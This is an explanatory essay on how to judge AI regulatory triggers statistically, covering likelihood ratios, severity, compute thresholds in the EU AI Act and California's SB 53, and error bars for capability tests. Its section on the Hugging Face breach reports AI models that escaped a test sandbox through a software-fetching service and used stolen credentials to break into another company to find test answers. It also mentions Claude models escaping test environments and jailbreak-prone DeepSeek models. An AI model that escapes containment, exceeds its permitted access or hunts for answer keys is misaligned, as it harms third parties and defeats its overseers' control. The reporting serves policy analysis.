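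The conditionality principle generalises an example from Cox (1958), *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*. The blog post *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example* (2017) gives a version with simple numbers. A woman tosses a coin to choose between weighing herself on a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. Her procedure is right three quarters of the time. But if she knows she used the bad scale, it would be odd to claim that the reading is 75% likely to be right.

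An AI regulator could easily make this mistake. Suppose that a testing institute has a thorough test, with false alarm and miss rates of 2% each, and a quick one, with rates of 38% each. Half of all models get each test, depending on which staff are free. Both error rates then average 20%, the same as for the invented compute trigger. With a 10% base rate, a flagged model has a 31% chance of being dangerous, as far as somebody who doesn't know which test the institute ran can tell. The probability is 84% if it ran the thorough test and 15% if it ran the quick one. Quoting the average error rate of 20% to the developer misleads her whichever test her model got.

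The problem gets worse if the institute applies Neyman and Pearson's method to both tests together. Suppose the average scores of dangerous and harmless models are four standard deviations apart on the better test and one apart on the poorer test. If the institute holds each test to 5% false alarms, the tests catch 99% and 26% of dangerous models, an average of 62.5%. Allowing 1.3% false alarms on the better test and 8.7% on the poorer one raises that average to 66% and keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. This rule is best for the population, but a harmless model that happens to get the poorer test now has an 8.7% chance of a false alarm, even though the institute accurately reports a rate of 5%.

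Under the conditionality principle, the evidential meaning of a result depends on the test that was actually run, not on others that might have been run. Birnbaum's other assumption, sufficiency, was that a summary of the data that keeps all the relevant information has the same evidential meaning as the full data. Most statisticians found both principles reasonable, but Birnbaum's theorem is that together they imply the likelihood principle, which many of the same statisticians rejected. Under the likelihood principle, two results have the same evidential meaning if their probabilities are proportional across all hypotheses, whatever else differed between the experiments, so results that might have occurred but didn't are irrelevant.

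Error rates are based largely on results that did not occur. The 5% false alarm rate includes scores such as 1.7, 2.4 and 4 that a harmless model could have had, even when the model in question scored 1.65. Under the likelihood principle, neither those scores nor a developer's plan to keep testing until it liked the result is evidence about the model. Savage, who favoured Bayesian methods, called the paper "a landmark in statistics".

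According to Giere, unpublished manuscripts show that by 1964 Birnbaum no longer thought that the likelihood principle gave an adequate account of evidence. He wrote to *Nature* that he was "not now" among the modern exponents of the likelihood concept, and crossed out "now" in the copies he circulated. He objected that the principle gives no protection against methods that will probably find strong evidence against a hypothesis even when it is true. He wanted both that protection and conditionality, but he had shown that he could not have both in general. Bayesian methods were complete, but he saw no adequate interpretation of their prior probabilities in scientific research.

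The conflict disappears when only two hypotheses are possible, as in the example where every model is either harmless or dangerous. A score with a likelihood ratio of 20 or more is at most a twentieth as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, so harmless models get such scores at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores. Judging each model by its likelihood ratio therefore also limits how often strong evidence is misleading. This limit can fail when there are many possible levels of capability, because a tester can look at the score first and then pick the level that fits it best.

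Statisticians still disagree about whether the theorem holds. Durbin's *On Birnbaum’s Theorem on the Relation Between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood* (1970) showed that the proof fails if conditionality applies only to features of the data that remain in the shortest sufficient summary. Mayo disputes the derivation on other grounds in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2014). *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015) mentions a newer proof by Greg Gandenberger that challenges her argument, and remarks that the principle "has few friends".

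Mayo and her opponents all accept Cox's point about the scales and disagree only about how much else follows from it. All of them would want the institute to report the error rates of the test it ran, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for their dispute to be settled.

### Evidence, belief and action

The statistician Richard Royall, the best-known recent defender of the law of likelihood, tried to settle the matter by separating three questions about data, which Mayo's *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) lists as what to believe, how to act, and how to interpret the observations as evidence. Royall held that the likelihood ratio addresses only the last.

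A score of 1.65 shows why it is useful to separate how strong the evidence is, what the regulator should believe and what she should do. The evidence favours danger by 3.7 to 1, which is weak. At a 10% base rate, the probability of danger is 29%, so the regulator should believe the model is probably harmless. But if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, she should still regulate it, because regulation is then justified at any probability of about 2% or more. Much of the confusion about triggers seems to come from using the false alarm rate to answer all three questions.

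### Severity

Mayo thinks that Royall's scheme gives up too much, and that error rates are part of what makes a result good evidence. Mayo and Spanos (2006) state this view most fully in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*. They agree with the critics that Neyman's theory is too coarse, because it treats all results on the same side of the cutoff alike. They propose recalculating the error rates after the test, using the score itself in place of the cutoff.

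A claim passes a severe test, in Mayo and Spanos's sense, if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Their informal example is a student who does very well in a hard exam. A behaviourist would justify crediting her with mastery because examiners who always do so for such scores are rarely wrong. Mayo and Spanos would say the inference is sound because of what the score shows about this student, since somebody who had not mastered most of the material would almost never have done so well.

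To apply this to the AI example, we have to treat the standard deviation of 1 as chance variation in the test. Each model then has a true mean, which is the average it would score over many repetitions. The severity of the claim that a model's true mean exceeds m is the probability that a model with a true mean of exactly m would score no higher than this one did. If the model scored 1.65, the claim that its true mean exceeds 1 has a severity of 0.74, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 1.65 − 1 = 0.65.

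| Claim | Severity at a score of 1.65 | Severity at a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True mean exceeds 0 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| True mean exceeds 1 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| True mean exceeds 2 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

A score of 1.65 is therefore good evidence that the model is more capable than a typical harmless model (mean 0). It is poor evidence that the model is more capable than a typical dangerous one (mean 2), because a model at exactly that level would score higher 64% of the time. These figures, like the likelihood ratio, stay the same when a legislature moves the cutoff.

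Severity also applies to models that score below the cutoff. Suppose a model scores 1.60, just under it, and its developer announces that the test found no dangerous capability. The severity of the claim that the model's true mean is no higher than 2 is 0.66, the probability that a model with a mean of 2 would have scored above 1.60, so the result isn't very reassuring. With a score of −0.5, the severity would be 0.99. Mayo and Spanos call the developer's mistake the fallacy of acceptance, and they found that Neyman had warned against it. He called it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had failed to reject it. On one occasion he required the test to have had at least about a 95% chance of detecting an important error. A cutoff of 1.645 detects only 64% of dangerous models, so by Neyman's standard a score below it does not show that a model is harmless.

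Likelihood ratios and severity also both show that barely crossing the cutoff is weaker evidence of danger when the test is very sensitive. Suppose a longer test puts dangerous models, on average, five standard deviations above harmless ones. With the cutoff still at 1.645, the false alarm rate is 5% and the miss rate is about 0.04%, far lower than before. But a model that scores 1.65 is much closer to the harmless average of 0 than to the dangerous average of 5. The likelihood ratio favours harmlessness by 70 to 1, and the severity of the claim that the true mean exceeds 5 is 0.0004. *A Statistical Paradox* (Lindley, 1957) shows more generally that a result can be significant at the 5% level and still leave the hypothesis it supposedly counts against 95% probable.

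### Where the two schools part

Royall would say that the score of 1.65 in the original test favours a mean of 2 over a mean of 0 by 3.7 to 1. Mayo and Spanos would reject the comparison. In their view, a choice between two exact values is "artificial", because the hypotheses in a proper test should cover every value that the mean might have. They have a point about AI models, which can have intermediate levels of ability. A mean of 2 fits the score only 1.2 times as well as a mean of 1, so the 3.7 could make a moderately capable model look like a dangerous one. A likelihood theorist can also compare 2 with 1, but would have to think of doing so.

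The disagreement about base rates is harder to resolve. Suppose that only 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous, and that every harmless model has a true mean of exactly 0. A model scoring 1.65 then has a 0.4% probability of being dangerous, but the severity of the claim that its mean exceeds 0 is still 0.95. A regulator who concluded that every model scoring above 1.645 has a mean above 0 would draw that conclusion about roughly 51 models in 1,000 and be wrong about 50 of them. Mayo and Spanos reply that severity is meant to measure "how well probed" a claim is, not the probability that it is true, and they attribute it to the whole test procedure rather than to the hypothesis.

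That reply is consistent, but it doesn't help a regulator who has a reliable base rate and must decide about one model. Ignoring the base rate would discard information that changes the answer from 29% to 0.4%. Severity is more useful to her when she has no reliable base rate, or when she needs to know how capable the model is, not just which of two groups it belongs to.

The schools also differ on whether the testing procedure matters once the score is known. Severity depends on how probable lower scores were, so changing the procedure can change the severity even if the score stays the same. This is an advantage for a regulator who suspects that a developer arranged the procedure to suit itself, but under the likelihood principle, evidence cannot depend on the probability of scores that did not occur.

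Experience with satellites suggests another reason to keep error rates. When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, operators calculate the probability of a collision and commonly dismiss the case if it is below 1 in 10,000. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 noisy predictions of an encounter in which the two objects were on course to collide. In 2% of them, the calculated probability was below this cutoff, so operators would have dismissed a certain collision. The miss rate for this encounter was therefore 200 times the 1 in 10,000 that the cutoff might seem to imply. The calculated probability also tends to be small when the tracking data are poor, so a dangerous encounter can appear safe because too little is known about it. They recommend controlling the miss rate directly, but acknowledge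 that a rate over hypothetical repetitions doesn't establish whether any one prediction is correct.

The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose a regulator acts only when a model is more likely than not to be dangerous. With a 10% base rate and the original test, she needs a score of 2.1 and misses 54% of dangerous models. If the test is half as good, with the groups only one standard deviation apart, she misses 96%. Each of her probabilities may be correct, but the poor test rarely produces one above 50%, even for a dangerous model. The fault is partly in the 50% requirement, which ignores how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. But she might not notice the problem if she looked at models one at a time and never calculated her rule's miss rate.

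### Which models to count

All these calculations assume we know which group of models the rates come from. A single model belongs to many groups, and a trigger can have different error rates in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The table below divides the 100 models in the compute example by whether their developers trained them heavily on biological data.

| | Heavy biological training | Other models | All models |
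|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| Harmless models caught | 2 of 14 | 16 of 76 | 18 of 90 |
| Miss rate | 33% | 0% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 14% | 21% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 67% | 20% | 31% |

We could put the chance that a caught biology model is dangerous at 67%, the rate among caught biology models, or at 31%, the rate for a broader class. The narrower class seems better because it uses more of what we know about the model. But the 67% comes from only six caught models, and the developer may argue for a still narrower class, such as biology models trained on plant data, which may include only one of the six or none. If we use everything we know, the class contains only the model itself, and we can't calculate a rate for it.

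Hacking saw this kind of difficulty in the foundations of statistical inference. In a review of Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Spanos (2019) quotes Hacking's remark that long-run frequency "has never been well defined", although statistical inference is chiefly about it. Mayo and Spanos think that the choice of long run can be guided by the particular error being examined. This gives a reasonable answer for a capability test. If a tester wants to know whether luck explains a high score, the natural long run is many repetitions of the test on the same model.

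Compute has no such repetitions. A developer may estimate a training run's compute badly, but the run used a fixed number of operations, and recounting them does not produce a spread of results as repeating a test does. It makes little sense to ask how often this model would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP if it had been harmless. We can only ask what share of harmless models exceed it, and the answer depends on which models we count. Likelihood ratios and severity don't avoid this problem, because for compute both require its distribution among dangerous and harmless models. A Bayesian can rely on her own judgement about the model instead, but then the trigger's record no longer establishes her probability.

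A legislature can choose the class for Neyman's purposes, because it wants to know how its rule will perform on the models the law will cover, and the text of the law largely determines which models those are. The choice is much harder to defend against a provider who challenges the AI Act's presumption. If the provider says its model was trained only on protein sequences, the regulator can quote an error rate for general-purpose models, but must also explain why a protein model should count as one.

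## Training compute as a trigger

A model's developer calculates its training compute from internal records, and anyone else has to estimate it. A compute trigger can misclassify a model either because this figure is wrong or because compute, even when counted perfectly, is only loosely related to danger.

### Counting the operations

One method starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. For an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion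 tokens of training data, that gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is above the European threshold and about a third of the American one. Many models send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, the formula uses only the active parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for any token, counts as a 50-billion-parameter model.

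The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and could therefore perform 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Real training runs are slower than that. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 of these chips running for 24 weeks would perform

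20,000 × 24 × (1.9 × 10^20) × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two methods give matching results here because I chose the inputs that way, but a developer can use one to check the other on a real model.

Outsiders have a harder time estimating training compute. If they know the chips and the running time, but can only place utilisation between 30% and 50%, their estimate ranges from 2.7 to 4.6 × 10^25. If the developer hasn't published the number of parameters or training tokens, and they can guess each only to within a factor of two, the range is 0.9 to 14.4 × 10^25. Both legal thresholds lie inside that range, so outsiders can't tell whether the model is too small for the European rules or large enough for the American ones.

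### What goes into the total

The laws also differ on which operations count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the first, large training run, and synthetic data is training material that another model wrote. California's definition covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but does not mention synthetic data.

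Whether synthetic data counts can matter a great deal for small models. Suppose a developer has the 400-billion-parameter model generate 12 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the synthetic data raises the small model's total more than fivefold, to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

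Heim and Koessler would rather count only pre-training compute. They point out that the research linking compute to performance used pre-training compute, that developers fine-tune the same model many times, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. The highest figure they knew of for a large model was 14%. Those figures are from 2024, and heavy reinforcement learning could add more. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote 5 trillion tokens of attempted answers and trained on all of them, at about eight operations per parameter for each token, that would add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 44% of its pre-training compute.

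Even a total that includes the compute used after pre-training wouldn't show how much these later stages improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper estimate, a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one pre-trained with 2 × 10^26, although its recorded total might have risen by only 1%.

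That gap arises because compute is an imperfect proxy, and more careful counting can't remove it. In the invented example of 100 models, the trigger missed 2 of the 10 dangerous ones even though every count was exact. Better records and audits could reduce errors in the count, but those errors matter mainly for models close to the threshold. Heim and Koessler don't think the exact counting method is critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold error in the count is equivalent to six months of growth.

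### A first filter, and what it lets through

Heim and Koessler still consider compute the best measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They base this on scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. More compute means lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. People also rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. Each step is a tendency with exceptions, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for risk.

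Their other arguments are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the calculation takes little work. A company that rents out chips can confirm the amount without learning how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a compute threshold tends to spare small developers. Other measures track danger better but are available too late or are too hard to obtain. Capability evaluations need a finished model, the number of users is unknown before release, and "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms, is much harder to measure. They would therefore use compute to decide which models to examine and capability evaluations to decide which ones to restrict.

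The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern that year when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill he signed a year later has the same weakness. Its supporters narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, partly by removing foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

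The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, cites DeepSeek's latest models at the time as examples of models that the law leaves out. They fell below 10^26 FLOP, yet American government testers found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This weakness doesn't establish that the models have the target condition, because a model that complies with a request for help with a nerve agent is dangerous only if it is also capable of providing that help.

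Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker gives too little weight to the purpose of compute thresholds and misdescribes the laws that already use them. They argue that a filter that only starts further scrutiny doesn't have to be accurate. They expect better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

The reply works well for false alarms but is much weaker for misses, because no later evaluation corrects them. Heim and Koessler answer that other laws cover part of the risk from small models. The promised gradual change also depends on someone updating the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition once a year, but the legislature would still have to act. Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds seems right, but Heim and Koessler also seem right that nothing better is available before training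 begins.

According to *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter, OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so using it would shorten the chain of reasoning and capture better algorithms that a count of operations misses. But a developer can measure it only once the model exists, and two companies' figures are comparable only if both test on the same text.

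### How many models will cross

A filter must also pass on no more models than the next stage can handle. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They also assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions found in records of 296 models from 2017 to 2023.

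| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated count, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Median forecast, end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% interval, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The records include only notable models, such as highly cited or very expensive ones, so the forecasts are probably too low, especially for models much smaller than the largest. But the laws won't cover some of the models, for example because their developers release them only in China.

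The forecast for 2028 can't be tested yet, but we can check whether the number of models above 10^26 is on course. If it grew at a steady percentage rate from 2 in April 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028, it would reach about 11 at the end of 2026 and 30 at the end of 2027. Crowell & Moring reported a "handful" of models in 2026 and cited a projection of about 30 by 2027, which suggests that the forecast is reasonable so far and perhaps slightly high. This check is weak because the later counts also depend on outside estimates, and it doesn't cover the forecast for 10^25.

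The table implies that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds proportionally less work each year. In April 2025, the lower threshold covered 15 times as many models as the higher one. By the end of 2028 it should cover only about twice as many, because most new models above 10^25 will also be above 10^26.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest model, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They expect this rule to catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That median is steady enough for an agency to plan its staffing around, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous models the rule would miss.

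### A line that stays put while abilities get cheaper

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model with a given ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would then fail to cover a growing number of models that have the ability.

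How fast the miss rate grows depends on how many models there are of each size. Kumar and Manning found that each tenfold band of model size received about ten times as much total compute as the band below it. That implies roughly equal numbers of models in each band, and I assume 15 a year, the middle of their forecast for the top band. I also assume that the largest model's training compute starts at 10^27 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, and that a model is dangerous if its training compute is at least the amount needed for the ability.

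After one year, the dangerous models lie between 3.3 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP, a range of 2.08 tenfold bands. The fixed line misses those below 10^26, which span 0.48 of a band, so its miss rate is 0.48/2.08, or 23%. The next table continues the calculation and compares the fixed line with one set at a tenth of the largest model's compute.

| Year | Compute needed | Largest model | Dangerous models released | Fixed line at 10^26: caught (miss rate) | Line at a tenth of the largest: caught (miss rate) |
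|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 15 | 15 (0%) | 15 (0%) |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^27 | 31 | 24 (23%) | 15 (52%) |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 47 | 33 (30%) | 15 (68%) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 64 | 42 (34%) | 15 (76%) |

The fixed line's miss rate levels off only because developers keep releasing larger models, which exceed it. If the largest model stayed at 10^27 FLOP, the miss rate would reach 59% by year 3. The line can also miss capable models. In year 3, a model just under the line can do what took 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, which is more than the largest model used at that time.

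The relative line does much worse because it rises while the danger point falls. It keeps the workload constant by leaving out most of the growth in dangerous models. That could still be sensible if danger depended on being ahead of everyone else. Heim and Koessler mention several reasons to raise a threshold over time, including better societal defences and evidence that the models it covers are harmless. For help with a biological or chemical weapon, the absolute view seems more plausible to me, since the existence of larger models doesn't make a nerve agent less lethal.

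A threshold of 10^25 would miss nothing in the first two years of this example and 10% in the third. It would also catch about 15 harmless models in year 0. When the compute needed falls threefold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold therefore delays the misses by about two years.

The example assumes a sharp boundary between dangerous and harmless models, which doesn't exist in reality. If the two groups overlapped somewhat, all three lines would also produce false alarms, and there would be some misses at the start.

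### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

A proposal for federal legislation made this choice a political dispute in late 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five things an AI law should contain. Anthropic proposed that the rules cover large developers from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the state laws' threshold.

David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said it would therefore burden smaller firms with rules meant for the most advanced systems, and that these firms could absorb the cost less easily than established companies.

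Rough arithmetic supports the point about fixed costs. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 22 million A100 chip-hours. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the run costs $33 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. Compliance costs of $2 million, as in the earlier example of setting a cutoff, would add 6% to the cost of this run but only 0.06% to the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run. Heim and Koessler expected this burden to reach more developers, because less wealthy ones can cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

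But Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, and the objection is much weaker if "large" means what it does in California. A startup with revenues under $500 million would then be exempt from the heavier duties however much compute it used. The drawback is that dangerous models from small companies would be exempt too.

In December, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, the higher threshold. If so, a threshold that California's legislature set to track the frontier excluded most of one leading company's new models. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how he had counted. Leaving out synthetic data or reinforcement learning could put a model's total below the threshold when the full count would be above it.

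His statement also appears to conflict with Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models. Both could be true if companies train a few very large models and release many smaller ones, or if the two men counted different things. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right from a claim about "most" models.

SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic as a company if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But some of the law's duties apply only to particular models. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a large developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new *frontier* model. If McCandlish is right, the law required no such report for most of that year's Claude models.

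### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face breach

McCandlish also wrote that, according to California's review, the law failed to cover the year's best-known AI incident because of its compute threshold. Most of the other evidence suggests a different reason.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. After reasoning that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, might hold the answers to the test, they broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a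 more capable unreleased model.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to National Law Review, these include unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters) or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from one of the law's catastrophic risks. A frontier model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also qualify, even if nobody is hurt. This category is the closest to what happened, but KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

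*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" is ambiguous here, but the natural reading is that the incident was not serious enough under the law. Two proposed changes also suggest this, since neither would move the compute threshold. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security.

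The review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations as baseline standards for all AI companies, wider incident reporting with emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Wider reporting addresses the definition of harm, while standards for every company would make a compute threshold less important. The recommendations are compatible with McCandlish's account but don't confirm it.

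Apart from its treatment of evaluations, the law makes a loss of control reportable only if a frontier model was involved *and* the harm was serious enough. The harm from the breach was not serious enough, so OpenAI would have had no duty to report it even with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The models involved may also have fallen short of the law's actual threshold of 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in October 2025 that analysts placed some of OpenAI's recent models above 10^26, which would make the company a frontier developer, but that does not show how much compute these particular models used. If they used less, a wider definition of harm would not have made the breach reportable by itself either.

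California's attorney general has since used other laws, suing OpenAI over the breach in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition.

The breach therefore counts as a miss by the trigger for incident reports. It is evidence of a miss by the compute trigger only if someone shows that the models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

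### From cases to a rate

A single dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would prove that the compute trigger misses some. Evidence from 2026 makes it very likely that such a model exists. Engadget reports that Claude models broke out of their test environments and got into three outside organisations. If most of the year's Claude models were below the threshold, at least one of the models involved may well have been too. McCandlish's statement doesn't identify which models were below it, so we can't be certain.

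Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many dangerous models there are on both sides of the threshold, because the rate is the share of all dangerous models that fall below it. Three known misses would mean a rate of 50% if there were six dangerous models, but 5% if there were 60. The share of all models that fall below the threshold can't be used instead, because the miss rate can vary widely while that share stays the same. For example, a company might release ten models, with seven below the threshold and three above it, all three of them dangerous. If one of the seven is also dangerous, the miss rate is 25%, and if five are, it is 63%.

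Publicly known incidents are also a poor sample. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier model developers to have disclosed such escapes, and that others may have had them without disclosing them. California's lawsuit describes the breach as one of 80 known incidents, but that count doesn't show how many models are dangerous, because one model can cause many incidents and a dangerous model may cause none before somebody misuses it.

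SB 53 won't supply the missing data. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy, but its duties fall on developers that cross the compute threshold, so it collects the least information about the models needed to calculate a miss rate. Someone would have to test models from both sides of the threshold for dangerous capabilities, including some with no record of trouble.

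## Chance variation in capability test scores

Models on both sides of a compute threshold will get slightly different scores each time they are tested. A capability test contains only some of the tasks that could reveal a dangerous ability, and a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard statistical methods to this problem, and later work has built on his formulas. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The model's true pass rate is the share of that supply it would pass, and its test score is an estimate of that rate.

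The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the true rate. For n independent questions that a model passes with probability p,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's true pass rate is 55%, the standard error of its test score is about 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.5 points with 400. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

Suppose a trigger catches every model that scores at least 50% on a test, and the test measures the right ability, so the trigger is meant to catch models with a true pass rate of at least 50%. The table shows how often it misses models with various true rates.

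| True pass rate | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,600 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| 52% | 31% | 20% | 5% |
| 55% | 13% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Lengthening the test soon makes a wrong verdict unlikely for a model at 55%, but a model exactly at the line gets the wrong verdict about half the time however long the test is. Jiang and Yang proved the same result for factory processes and showed that the range of doubtful cases shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Here, a 100-question test gives the wrong verdict more than 5% of the time for true rates between about 41% and 58%. With 400 questions the range is 46% to 54%, and with 10,000 it is 49.2% to 50.8%.

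A regulator who mainly wants to avoid misses can set the cutoff below the pass rate that worries her. On a 100-question test with a cutoff of 42%, the trigger misses a model with a true pass rate of 50% only 4% of the time, but it also flags a model with a true rate of 45%, which lacks the target condition, 76% of the time. A longer test reduces these false positives. With 400 questions and a cutoff of 46%, the miss rate is about the same, but the trigger flags the 45% model only 36% of the time.

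### Comparing a model with an earlier one

A trigger could also ask whether a new model is more capable than one that regulators already accept. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions this takes when both models answer the same ones. For a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of overlooking a real one, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²,

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two models' scores. In Miller's example, V is 1/9 and d is 3 percentage points, so the test needs about 969 questions. Using the same questions for both models helps because some questions are hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out. In the example this cuts the variance by a third. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026)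 extends the method to any number of models.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests. Most tests of advanced abilities contain far fewer, because experts have to write and check each task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that specialised tests often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task.

### Related questions and repeated runs

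The standard error formula above holds only for independent questions. Questions about the same passage are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's correction adds a term that grows when a model does unusually well, or unusually badly, on related questions together. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. The test was therefore as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

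When questions come in equal groups of m, n questions give as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation within a group. For example, 100 questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 give as much information as 33 independent ones. The chance of missing the model with a true rate of 55% then rises from 13% to more than 25%.

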